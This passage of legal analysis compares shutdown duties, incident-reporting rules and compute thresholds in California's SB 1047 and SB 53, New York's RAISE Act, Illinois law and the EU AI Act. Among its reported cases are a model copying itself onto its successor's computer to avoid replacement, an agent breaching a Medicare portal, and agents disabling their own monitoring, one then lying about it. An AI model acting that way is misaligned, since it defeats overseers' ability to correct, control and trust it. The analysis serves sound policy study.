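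The point about hardware addresses only part of the complaint. Separate software runs a model's weights, so a switch hidden in the weights file would be hard to build and probably easy to remove. A duty to be able to switch off machines is much more practical for a company with its own servers. But it doesn't help the developer of an open-weight model, who doesn't control the hardware other people run it on.

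The words "controlled by a developer" limited what a developer had to be able to switch off, but in June the drafters attached them only to derivatives. This was probably enough to exclude downloaded copies outside the developer's control, because the bill's definition of a derivative included unmodified copies. However, a downloaded copy is also a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A cautious lawyer might have worried that it also counted as "a covered model", and that part of the definition of full shutdown had no condition about control.

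The final wording removed this doubt. By 22 August, LegiPlex shows, the second item had become "a covered model controlled by a developer". The drafters had also changed "any of the following" to "all of the following", so a developer could no longer argue that the ability to halt training was enough.

These changes met the open-weight objection to the shutdown duty, though the Chamber's coalition still opposed the bill.

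### Two models under each version

Suppose one company runs its model on its own servers and offers it only through its own website. Another publishes its model's weights, and a stranger runs an unmodified copy on a rented server in a large data centre. Neither company has certified its model as lacking hazardous capabilities. The table shows whether each company had to be able to stop its model.

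| Text | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight copy on a stranger's rented server |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February and 16 April 2024 | Yes | Yes, if "a person" means anyone; no, if it means the developer |
| 5 June 2024 | Yes, unless standard customer terms count as an excluded licence | No, if anyone could download it on standard terms; otherwise arguable |
| 20 June 2024 | Yes | Probably not |
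| 22 August 2024 and enrolled | Yes | No |

The redrafting made little difference to the first company. The second company would still have needed to be able to stop its own training runs and any copies under its control. An unrelated developer whose fine-tuning created a new covered model would have needed to be able to shut that model down.

### Stolen and escaped copies

The control condition also excluded copies that a developer never meant to release. If thieves steal a model's weights and run them on their own machines, the developer does not control that copy. The same is true if a model copies itself to an outside server.

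This fits poorly with the committee's description of the duty as covering "rogue models they themselves control", because a developer may no longer control a model that has gone rogue. A year later, in its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an experiment in which a model due to be replaced inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. SB 1047's final definition would have covered such a copy while the developer still controlled it, but probably not after it reached someone else's computer.

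The drafters probably couldn't have closed this gap, because a company can't switch off a computer it can't find or access. The bill relied instead on its security requirements and its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

Publishing a model's weights was a more serious decision because the developer could not fully shut the model down afterward. If a company discovers a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model that day. The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering downloads, but existing copies will keep working. A court judging whether the risk of a release was reasonable could have considered that difference.

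### The cloud company's switch

SB 1047 gave companies that operate large computing clusters a separate shutdown duty, which applied when a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model. Under the April text, published by the California Legislature, the operator had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency", a term the bill did not define.

The June amendments removed the reference to an emergency and applied the duty to the computing resources. In the enrolled text, the operator had to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". This applied to all of the customer's models, including those too small to count as covered models.

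The definition of full shutdown described stopping training runs and models, but this duty required the operator to carry out a full shutdown "of any resources", meaning machines. A court would presumably have ignored the definition here and required the operator to be able to cut off the customer's computing power.

This duty would rarely have helped with open-weight models, because running a finished model takes far less computation than training one. Suppose the stranger's rented server has eight chips, each performing the 4×10^14 useful operations a second assumed in earlier examples. The server would need nearly a thousand years to perform 10^26 operations. The cloud company could still disconnect the server, but the bill would not have required it to prepare to do so.

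The bill's penalties for lacking a shutdown capability were also uneven, because a cloud company could have owed one before any harm or imminent threat, while a developer could not.

### Court-ordered shutdown and deletion

The April text also let courts order "the full shutdown of a covered model" as a remedy for a violation, and separately let them order a developer to delete a model and its weights.

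The April text allowed injunctions and deletion orders only in cases of harm or an imminent threat. This condition was in a different paragraph from the shutdown order and, read literally, did not apply to it. By June, however, the committee's staff were describing the condition as a limit on both deletion and shutdown orders.

In August, as Calvin noted, the drafters stopped naming either remedy. The enrolled text still allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge could still have ordered a company to stop running a dangerous model. An order against an open-weight developer could have ended its own use and distribution of the model, but would not have stopped other people from using their copies.

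Removing the explicit reference to deletion probably mattered more to developers than removing the one to shutdown. A company can restart a model after fixing a problem or winning an appeal, but if it has deleted every copy of the weights, it must first repeat a training run that cost more than $100 million. A judge could perhaps still have ordered deletion under the general wording, even though it no longer mentioned deletion.

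### Shutting down a model that others depend on

The enrolled text, reproduced by AGORA, required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk that the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The June text had no such clause.

Suppose an electricity company uses a fine-tuned version of a model to balance supply and demand, and the developer runs that version on its own servers. Switching everything off on a hot afternoon might cause a blackout. The clause would have required the developer to consider this risk, and perhaps to warn the company first or keep that version running until engineers could take over. It would still have allowed an immediate shutdown if the model was dangerous enough.

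The clause conflicts slightly with the definition. Once the drafters had changed "any" to "all", a full shutdown meant stopping every derivative under the developer's control, so a developer that left the electricity company's version running would not have completed one. This would usually not have mattered, because the bill itself did not order shutdowns. But if the developer had promised in its safety protocol to carry out a full shutdown after a certain kind of incident, exempting the electricity company could have broken that promise, so a careful developer would have written the exception into its protocol.

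### SB 53 asks only for disclosure

In July 2025 Wiener agreed to amend his next bill so that a large developer's safety protocol had to disclose whether the company could fully shut down a model in a critical incident. Committee staff stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require this capability, so a developer could comply by disclosing that it had none.

The amendment kept SB 1047's condition that the shutdown requirement applied only to developers that retained control of their models, since open-weight models, in the staff's words, "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance".

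The disclosure would have been less informative than it sounds, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can nearly always answer yes, and the open-weight developers who would have to answer no did not have to answer. It would have been more useful to ask how long a shutdown takes, who can order one at night and whether the company has ever rehearsed one.

The requirement lasted less than two months. The law that Newsom signed does not contain it, and only two versions were printed after July, on 2 and 5 September, so the drafters must have removed it in one of those. They may have been responding to opposition, since the committee presented the September changes in general as a response to opponents, but that does not show that anyone objected to this requirement. The drafters may also have thought it unnecessary, because the July text separately required developers to describe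 how they would respond to a critical safety incident.

SB 53 as enacted does not require developers to have a shutdown capability or to disclose whether they have one. The duties that New York and Illinois copied from it do not require either. A large developer has to maintain a shutdown capability only if it promises one in its published framework.

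## Safety incident: what has to be reported

SB 1047 would have required developers to tell the state when something went seriously wrong with a covered model, and the enacted state laws require the same for frontier models. The definition of a safety incident determines which events developers must report. SB 1047's definition covered events that made a disaster more likely. SB 53's early drafts went further in some respects, but in September 2025 the drafters narrowed the definition so that most events count only if they have injured or killed someone. New York and Illinois then adopted California's wording.

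### Events that increase the risk

The enrolled text of SB 1047, reproduced by AGORA, defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" in any of four ways:

- a model acts on its own, other than at a user's request
- someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights "escape"
- technical or administrative controls fail critically
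- someone uses a model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm

A developer had to report an incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. The duty covered only the developer's own model and the derivatives it controlled.

The risk condition worked well for thefts but less well for a model's own misbehaviour. If thieves copy the weights of a model that can help design a virus, more people have the model, so the risk has clearly increased. But a model that breaks into a database unprompted could probably have done the same thing the day before, so the break-in usually reveals a danger that already existed. A developer could have argued that such an incident did not increase the risk.

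The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 largely avoided this problem. The New York State Senate text of the Act had almost the same list but counted an event if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A break-in by an unprompted model is such evidence even if it doesn't change the model. The Act also counted any known case of critical harm.

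### SB 53's triggers from July to September

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" and lists triggers without a general risk condition. The table compares the enacted text, from AGORA, with the two July texts, both from an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Trigger | 8 July | 17 July, current through August | 5 September, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
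| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or removal | The same | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | The same | The same, under a narrower definition of the risk |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or bodily injury |
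| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | The same | Only if the deception also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| Danger threshold | None | A model reaches one of the developer's own thresholds for the first time | None |

Removing property damage from the loss-of-control trigger exempted some incidents that cause less than $1 billion in damage from reporting. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and steals $800 million from several banks without hurting anyone. Both July texts would have required the developer to report this. The enacted text does not, because the theft is too small to count as a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury.

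The threshold trigger stayed in the bill for less than two months. In July the committee's staff had noticed that developers already used such thresholds. OpenAI, for example, had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its high-risk threshold. Under the 17 July text, OpenAI would have had to report the first model that crossed that threshold.

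A model doing well on a test is a little odd to call an incident, because nothing has gone wrong. The trigger also gave developers a reason to set their thresholds high. Removing it probably lost the state less information than the other changes did, because a large developer must still summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and send the state regular summaries about models it uses internally.

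In its September analysis, the committee listed limiting some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm" among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The threshold trigger is not on that list. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post explaining the signed law, also traces the injury requirement to the last amendments.

The committee's explanation of the reporting system stayed the same when the definition changed. In both July and September, staff wrote that reporting would let the state deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", and they described SB 53 and the RAISE Act as defining incidents similarly. By September, though, California's bill no longer covered a theft of model weights that hurt nobody, while New York's did.

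### A bioweapon that nobody has used

The narrowing had an awkward effect on SB 53's emergency rule. Since 17 July, the bill had required a developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The committee had added this requirement because it doubted that the Attorney General, who then received the reports, could respond quickly enough. It gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon.

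Under the enacted definition, that discovery may not be a critical safety incident. If the weapon is still in a freezer, it has not caused any harm. Nobody has taken the model's weights, and the model has neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. The emergency rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so read literally, it might not require the developer to call anyone until the weapon had caused harm. A legal duty matters most for irresponsible companies, since any responsible company would call the police anyway.

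A court might try to avoid this result, perhaps by treating the weapon's existence as a harm. The text makes that difficult, because the definition refers to harm *resulting from* a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death, injury or property damage. SB 1047 would have covered the discovery much more easily, as an unauthorised use that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

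The emergency rule still has some use, because it gives the developer 24 hours to report when an agent has lost contact with its operators, has injured one person, and may injure more. The deception trigger is the only remaining trigger that does not depend on harm, so it can apply before anyone is hurt.

### The employee who saw the weights by mistake

The Business Software Alliance made the best argument for the narrowing in its letter of 21 August 2025. It described a clerical error that briefly gives an employee access to a model's weights. The employee changes nothing, but the company would still have to report the access because it was unauthorised. The group feared "over-notification" that would not promote safety.

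The example is sound, because the July wording set no minimum level of seriousness and a large company probably makes such mistakes fairly often. An office that receives hundreds of reports about misassigned passwords may overlook a report about a spy.

The burden on the company would have been smaller than the letter implies. A report needed only the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short, plain statement of what happened. The July amendments also gave a developer 30 days to correct a violation before the state could impose a penalty, provided the violation was unknowing and endangered nobody. The enacted law has no such grace period, although the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had asked for 60 days.

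The drafters removed much more than the clerical error. Suppose thieves exploit a flaw in common server software to copy the weights of three companies' models, one a month. Under the July text, the first company would have had to report the theft to the state within 15 days, and the state could have told federal agencies, perhaps in time to protect the other two companies. Under the enacted text, the companies don't have to report any of the thefts unless someone is injured. By then the thieves may have had the models for a year, and the developer may not know that the attacker used its model.

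Events like these are near misses, which Newsom's expert group had said governments learn about through incident reporting in other fields. Investigators can study many near misses for each disaster. A system that collects only reports of injuries will give them very little to study, especially for a technology whose worst accidents may have no precedent.

The drafters could have answered the Business Software Alliance with a narrower amendment that required a report of unauthorised access to weights only if it materially increased catastrophic risk, the condition they added to the deception trigger. This would have excluded the clerical error and usually covered the thefts. However, companies would have had to judge what "materially increased" meant, and the Alliance had complained about vague terms in the same letter. Injury is easier to recognise, but it is a poor test for stolen weights,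 because a report is supposed to help interrupt the chain of events before anyone is injured.

The group also rightly pointed out in its letter that it was unclear whether "harm" from a catastrophic risk had to be as large as the definition specifies or could be smaller. The drafters did not clarify this in the enacted wording. The more natural reading is that the risk has materialised only when harm of the defined size has occurred.

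### Deadlines and recipients

| Text | Who reports | Ordinary deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled | Developers of covered models | 72 hours from learning of the incident or reasonably believing it happened | Attorney General |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Large developers | 15 days from discovery | Attorney General |
| SB 53, enacted | All frontier developers | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
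| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Large developers | 72 hours from learning of the incident or reasonably believing it happened | Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency division |
| RAISE Act, amended | All frontier developers | 72 hours from determining that an incident happened or reasonably believing it did | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | All frontier developers | 72 hours from reasonably believing that an incident happened | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |

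The three enacted laws and the 17 July text also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

Opponents of SB 53 objected even to a 15-day reporting deadline. The Business Software Alliance argued that reporting would divert staff from an incident still in progress. It also called "discovery" vague because a company might first suspect an incident, then reasonably believe one had occurred, and only later confirm it. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition wanted more flexibility because a company might not have all the facts by the deadline.

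The September text partly addressed the coalition's objection by letting developers amend a report when they learn more, but the coalition repeated the objection. The drafters never clarified "discovery", so a company in California can plausibly wait until it has confirmed an incident. New York's wording removes that option, but in the way the software companies would have liked least, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the reporting period.

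The coalition also complained that a developer cannot report on systems it does not control. SB 53 does not solve that problem, because it lacks SB 1047's limit to derivatives the developer controls.

New York's chapter amendment kept the faster deadline but dropped the broader definition. MultiState reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law. The amendment's Senate bill has California's four triggers, including the injury requirements. Events that merely provide evidence of increased risk no longer count as safety incidents.

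The New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents reporting on reasonable belief as one way New York goes beyond California. This is true of the timing, but the developer must reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. A New York developer that knows its weights have been stolen, but has no reason to think anyone has been hurt, therefore does not have to report the theft.

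Illinois made the same choice, and its definition, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, has the same triggers as California's. From January 2027, a developer operating in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline, even though California allows 12 more days.

Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report as large ones, but California's fines for failing to report apply only to large ones, as do the fines in Illinois's main penalty clause. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has the same maximums as New York.

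### The agent incidents of 2026

Only California's law was in force in 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. The results below assume that the models involved were trained using more than 10^26 operations. If they were trained using fewer, California encourages a report but does not require one.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

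On those facts, the breach is probably not a critical safety incident. The agent got into a government's data, not a model's weights. Even if OpenAI had lost control of the agent, that would count only if it caused death or bodily injury. An unsupervised cyberattack can create a catastrophic risk, but this one's minor effects were far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state's best argument would be that a smaller harm of the same kind is enough, relying on the ambiguity the Business Software Alliance had pointed out, but that argument is weak. The deception trigger would apply only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

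The July wording would have given the state a better case because it counted loss of control that damaged property. Lawyers could have argued over whether exposed data or the cost of securing the portal was property damage. The first version of the RAISE Act would probably have required a report, because an agent's break-in to a government system is fairly strong evidence that the agent could commit a more serious crime without human help.

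A report to California might not have helped Australia. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

The second example is closer. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

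The agent that misread an instruction and weakened the monitoring, but did not lie, is probably outside the definition because the trigger requires "deceptive techniques". The July text had the same requirement. SB 1047 might have covered the case as a critical failure of technical controls, since a developer with weakened monitoring is less likely to notice a more serious problem.

Whether OpenAI would have to report the agent that lied is arguable, for two reasons. First, the deception must serve to subvert the controls or monitoring, and the agent lied after disabling its monitoring. The state could answer that a false denial also subverts the monitoring by keeping it weak for longer. Second, and harder to settle, the episode must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator could argue that a model that disables its monitoring and hides the fact has shown an ability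 it would need to evade control altogether. OpenAI could answer that an isolated and perhaps benign error does not demonstrate such a risk.

OpenAI's lack of an explanation weakens the case for reporting the event, since it is hard to say that something nobody understands has *demonstrated* an increased risk. This seems backwards, because a regulator would particularly want to hear about an unexplained failure of this kind.

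For the last test, suppose a criminal group copies the weights of a company's most capable model and offers them for sale, but nobody is injured. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have required a report within 72 hours if the model was dangerous enough for the theft to increase the risk of a critical harm. Both July versions of SB 53 would have required a report within 15 days, however dangerous the model was. None of the enacted laws requires one. If a buyer uses the model to injure one person six months later, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, and the California deadline runs from the day the developer discovers that the model was used this way.

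The table gives the likely result for each event.

| Event | SB 1047, enrolled | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, 17 July 2025 | Enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee sees weights through a clerical error | No | No | Yes | No |
| Criminals steal a dangerous model's weights; no injury | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A developer learns its model helped make an unused bioweapon | Yes | Yes | Only if this shows the model has first reached a threshold | Probably not |
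| An agent breaches the Medicare portal | Arguable | Probably | Arguable | Probably not |
| An agent weakens monitoring without lying | Arguable | Arguable | Probably not | Probably not |
| An agent weakens monitoring and denies it | Arguable | Probably | Probably | Arguable |

The state might still learn of the monitoring cases from the summaries of internal risk assessments that large frontier developers normally send every three months. Their frameworks must cover the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. If OpenAI was using the agents internally and assessed what they had done, the summary should reflect that assessment. But the company decides what to assess, and a summary may contain much less detail than an incident report.

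Outsiders would struggle to find out whether OpenAI filed a report on any of these events, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The public can also report incidents to the California office, but the office does not have to review these reports.

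## General-purpose AI model with systemic risk: the European Union's definition

The European Union's law covers many models that the American state laws leave out, because its main compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of theirs, and it has no revenue test. A model above that threshold is normally a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Most of the 2026 Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are probably in this category.

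When the European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) in April 2021, the draft had no term for general-purpose models. Negotiators tried two other terms before settling on "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

### From intended use to model size

The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by their purpose. It classed software that sorted job applications as high-risk, but not spam filters. Language models have no single purpose, so the proposal put almost no duties on the companies that trained them. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the finished Act, links the later addition of general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI.

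The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each amend a Commission proposal and then negotiate a common text. In December 2022 the Council introduced the term "general purpose AI system" for a system that its provider intended to perform generally applicable functions, such as translation or speech recognition. If others might use the system for a high-risk purpose, the provider had to meet the high-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission would adapt later. A provider could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, so a company could not rely on it if it knew that customers were using its chatbot to screen job applicants.

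In June 2023 Parliament instead used the term "foundation model", which it defined as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. (California's SB 53 later used almost the same three conditions.) All providers of foundation models of any size would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

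OpenAI had sought lighter treatment in a paper it gave EU officials in September 2022, arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. TIME magazine, which later obtained the paper, reported that Google and Microsoft had also argued for putting the strictest duties on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use. OpenAI got part of what it had requested, since Parliament's text did not treat foundation models as inherently high-risk, but the text still regulated the models themselves.

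France, Germany and Italy objected to that in November 2023. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Companies would publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a prominent AI startup, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was publicly arguing for regulating products instead of models, and one of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. This is good evidence that Mistral had access to the French government and agreed with it, but does not show who shaped the paper.

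Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. The three governments got a code that developers could follow to comply, but the underlying duties were binding, and the heaviest applied only to the largest models. The Commission said at the time that the 10^25 threshold captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Mistral's models were then well below it.

The table shows what the provider of a language model would have owed for the model itself, at two sizes.

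| Text | Term | Trained with 5×10^24 operations | Trained with 3×10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Council, December 2022 | General purpose AI system | Adapted high-risk requirements, unless it excluded high-risk uses | The same |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation model | Risk reduction, documentation and registration | The same |
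| Three-country paper, November 2023 | Foundation model | A published description under a code of conduct | The same |
| Final Act | General-purpose AI model, with or without systemic risk | Documentation and copyright duties | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |

### The final wording

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many other systems. The definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". That exclusion attracted little attention until 2026.

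Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model.

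The EU's definition of "systemic risk" is much broader than California's definition of "catastrophic risk". It sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and it can include discrimination or interference in elections. It is also much vaguer, so a developer reading only the Act could not tell which risks it had to test for.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

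Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it decides on its own whether a model has systemic risk. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the types of input and output the model handles. They also include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two criteria concern reach: the number of registered end users, and the model's impact on the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access.

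The annex mentions biological sequences as one kind of input or output, but the Commission probably could not designate a specialised protein-design model, because only a *general-purpose* model can have systemic risk under the Act. The mention of biological sequences would matter for a broad model that can also handle genetic data. Like SB 53, this part of the European law mostly leaves out specialised models.

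### Rebutting the presumption

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company should estimate its total training compute before it starts the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits. It can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception to the presumption of systemic risk.

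Suppose a company trains an ordinary chatbot with 1.2×10^25 operations in late 2026, when the strongest models have used more than ten times as much. The company has a decent case against classifying the chatbot as a systemic-risk model, because the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise. The chatbot's benchmark results could show that it is far behind the strongest models.

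The company must supply evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It can't argue that its safety filters remove the risk, since the Commission treats filters as a way of meeting the duties. The duties continue while the Commission considers the company's arguments and end if it accepts them, but the company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

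A model below the threshold can also enter the category. Better training methods might let a company match the leading models with 8×10^24 operations, which would cost about $11 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed in earlier examples. Read literally, the Act would cover that model as soon as it had high-impact capabilities. But the guidelines require notification only when a model meets a compute test, so the company might not tell the Commission about it.

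The Commission can identify a model with systemic risk itself or act on an alert from its AI Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. If it designates a model based on the annex, the provider's duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Article 51(3), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Parliament or the Council can block an amendment within three months. SB 53 as enacted gives no California official a similar power.

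### What providers owe

Providers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about their models to the companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to qualifying open-source models, unless they have systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce their systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware against attack. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

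The EU's duty to reduce risk goes further than SB 53, which relies on each company's own framework. Under Article 55(2), quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider can rely on a code of practice to show compliance. A provider that follows neither the code nor an official European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission can therefore reject a weak plan even if the company follows it.

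### Ten to the twenty-third

The Act sets no numerical threshold for the lower tier, and "significant generality" is hard to measure. The guidelines therefore use an indicative test, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

The figure comes from a passage in the Act's introductory recitals about models with at least a billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data. For a billion parameters, 10^23 operations correspond to

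10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

or about 17 trillion tokens, a very large amount of text for a model of that size.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22. It raised the number after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were unrepresentative, because universities and nonprofits had trained them purely for research. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that meeting the test created a presumption the provider had to rebut in the working paper, but is only an indication in the final guidelines. Both changes favoured developers and followed a public consultation, but the Commission's explanation of the higher figure does not mention any company's request.

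The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above even the higher figure, and another 126 that might be above it.

The test has exceptions. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 operations, is not general-purpose even though it produces text, because it does one thing. A smaller model that can competently do many things is also an exception, and is general-purpose.

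The guidelines also avoid a problem that the American laws have with "new" and "substantially modified" models. They treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, through all the provider's later changes, until people stop using it. A provider must assess risks continuously during that period, so it can't reset its duties by giving an updated model a new name.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

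According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

Take the earlier example of a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, which another firm fine-tunes with 4×10^25. A third of the original is about 6.7×10^25, so the firm has not become a provider. It would have to spend about $93 million on computing, at $2 per chip-hour, to reach that level. (The final text of SB 1047 would have made it responsible for the new model.)

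The result changes if the firm does not know how much compute the original took and can't reasonably estimate it. The guidelines then use 10^25 operations in place of the unknown figure, because the original is a systemic-risk model. The threshold is a third of that, or 3.3×10^24 operations, which cost about $4.6 million. The firm has used twelve times as much, so it is presumably a provider with the full set of systemic-risk duties.

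The same fine-tuning therefore makes the firm a provider only if the original developer has kept its training compute secret. The fallback is understandable, since a firm could otherwise avoid responsibility by not asking how much compute was used. But the firm can't make the developer answer, and outside estimates of training compute can be badly wrong, as those for Claude were.

Both tests also miss cheap but dangerous changes, such as the $500 fine-tune described earlier, which removes a model's refusals. The Commission could argue that anyone who makes such a change is still a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so it would need a good reason to depart from that figure.

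### Which risks are systemic

The Act left the list of systemic risks to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. The code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for providers to show that they comply with the Act.

| Version | Risks every signatory had to assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Providers to consider further risks |
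| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Providers must consider risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society when identifying systemic risks |

The third draft provoked the strongest objections. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in March 2025. They argued that making these assessments voluntary reinterpreted a law the legislature had already passed. They had a good point, since Article 3(65) names fundamental rights alongside public health and safety. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting process.

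Google and Meta, by contrast, had complained that earlier drafts of the code demanded more than the Act did. The narrower list suited them, but they had also objected to much else, including outside testing, so their complaints are weak evidence of why assessing the risk of discrimination became optional.

The final code moved part of the way back toward the first draft. Suppose a provider learns that its model, which thousands of employers use, ranks job applicants with foreign names lower. The first draft would have required the provider to assess this as a systemic risk, and the third would have let the provider ignore it. Under the final code, the provider must consider whether the risk is systemic but may conclude that it is not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused.

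The argument continued after enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the code's four risks. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, urged the Commission not to spend its enforcement resources solely on cyberattacks and loss of control.

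### Serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European definition is broader than the American ones in that it includes property damage and violations of rights even if nobody is hurt. If an agent stole $800 million without injuring anyone, the theft would probably be a serious incident in Europe, though not a critical safety incident in California.

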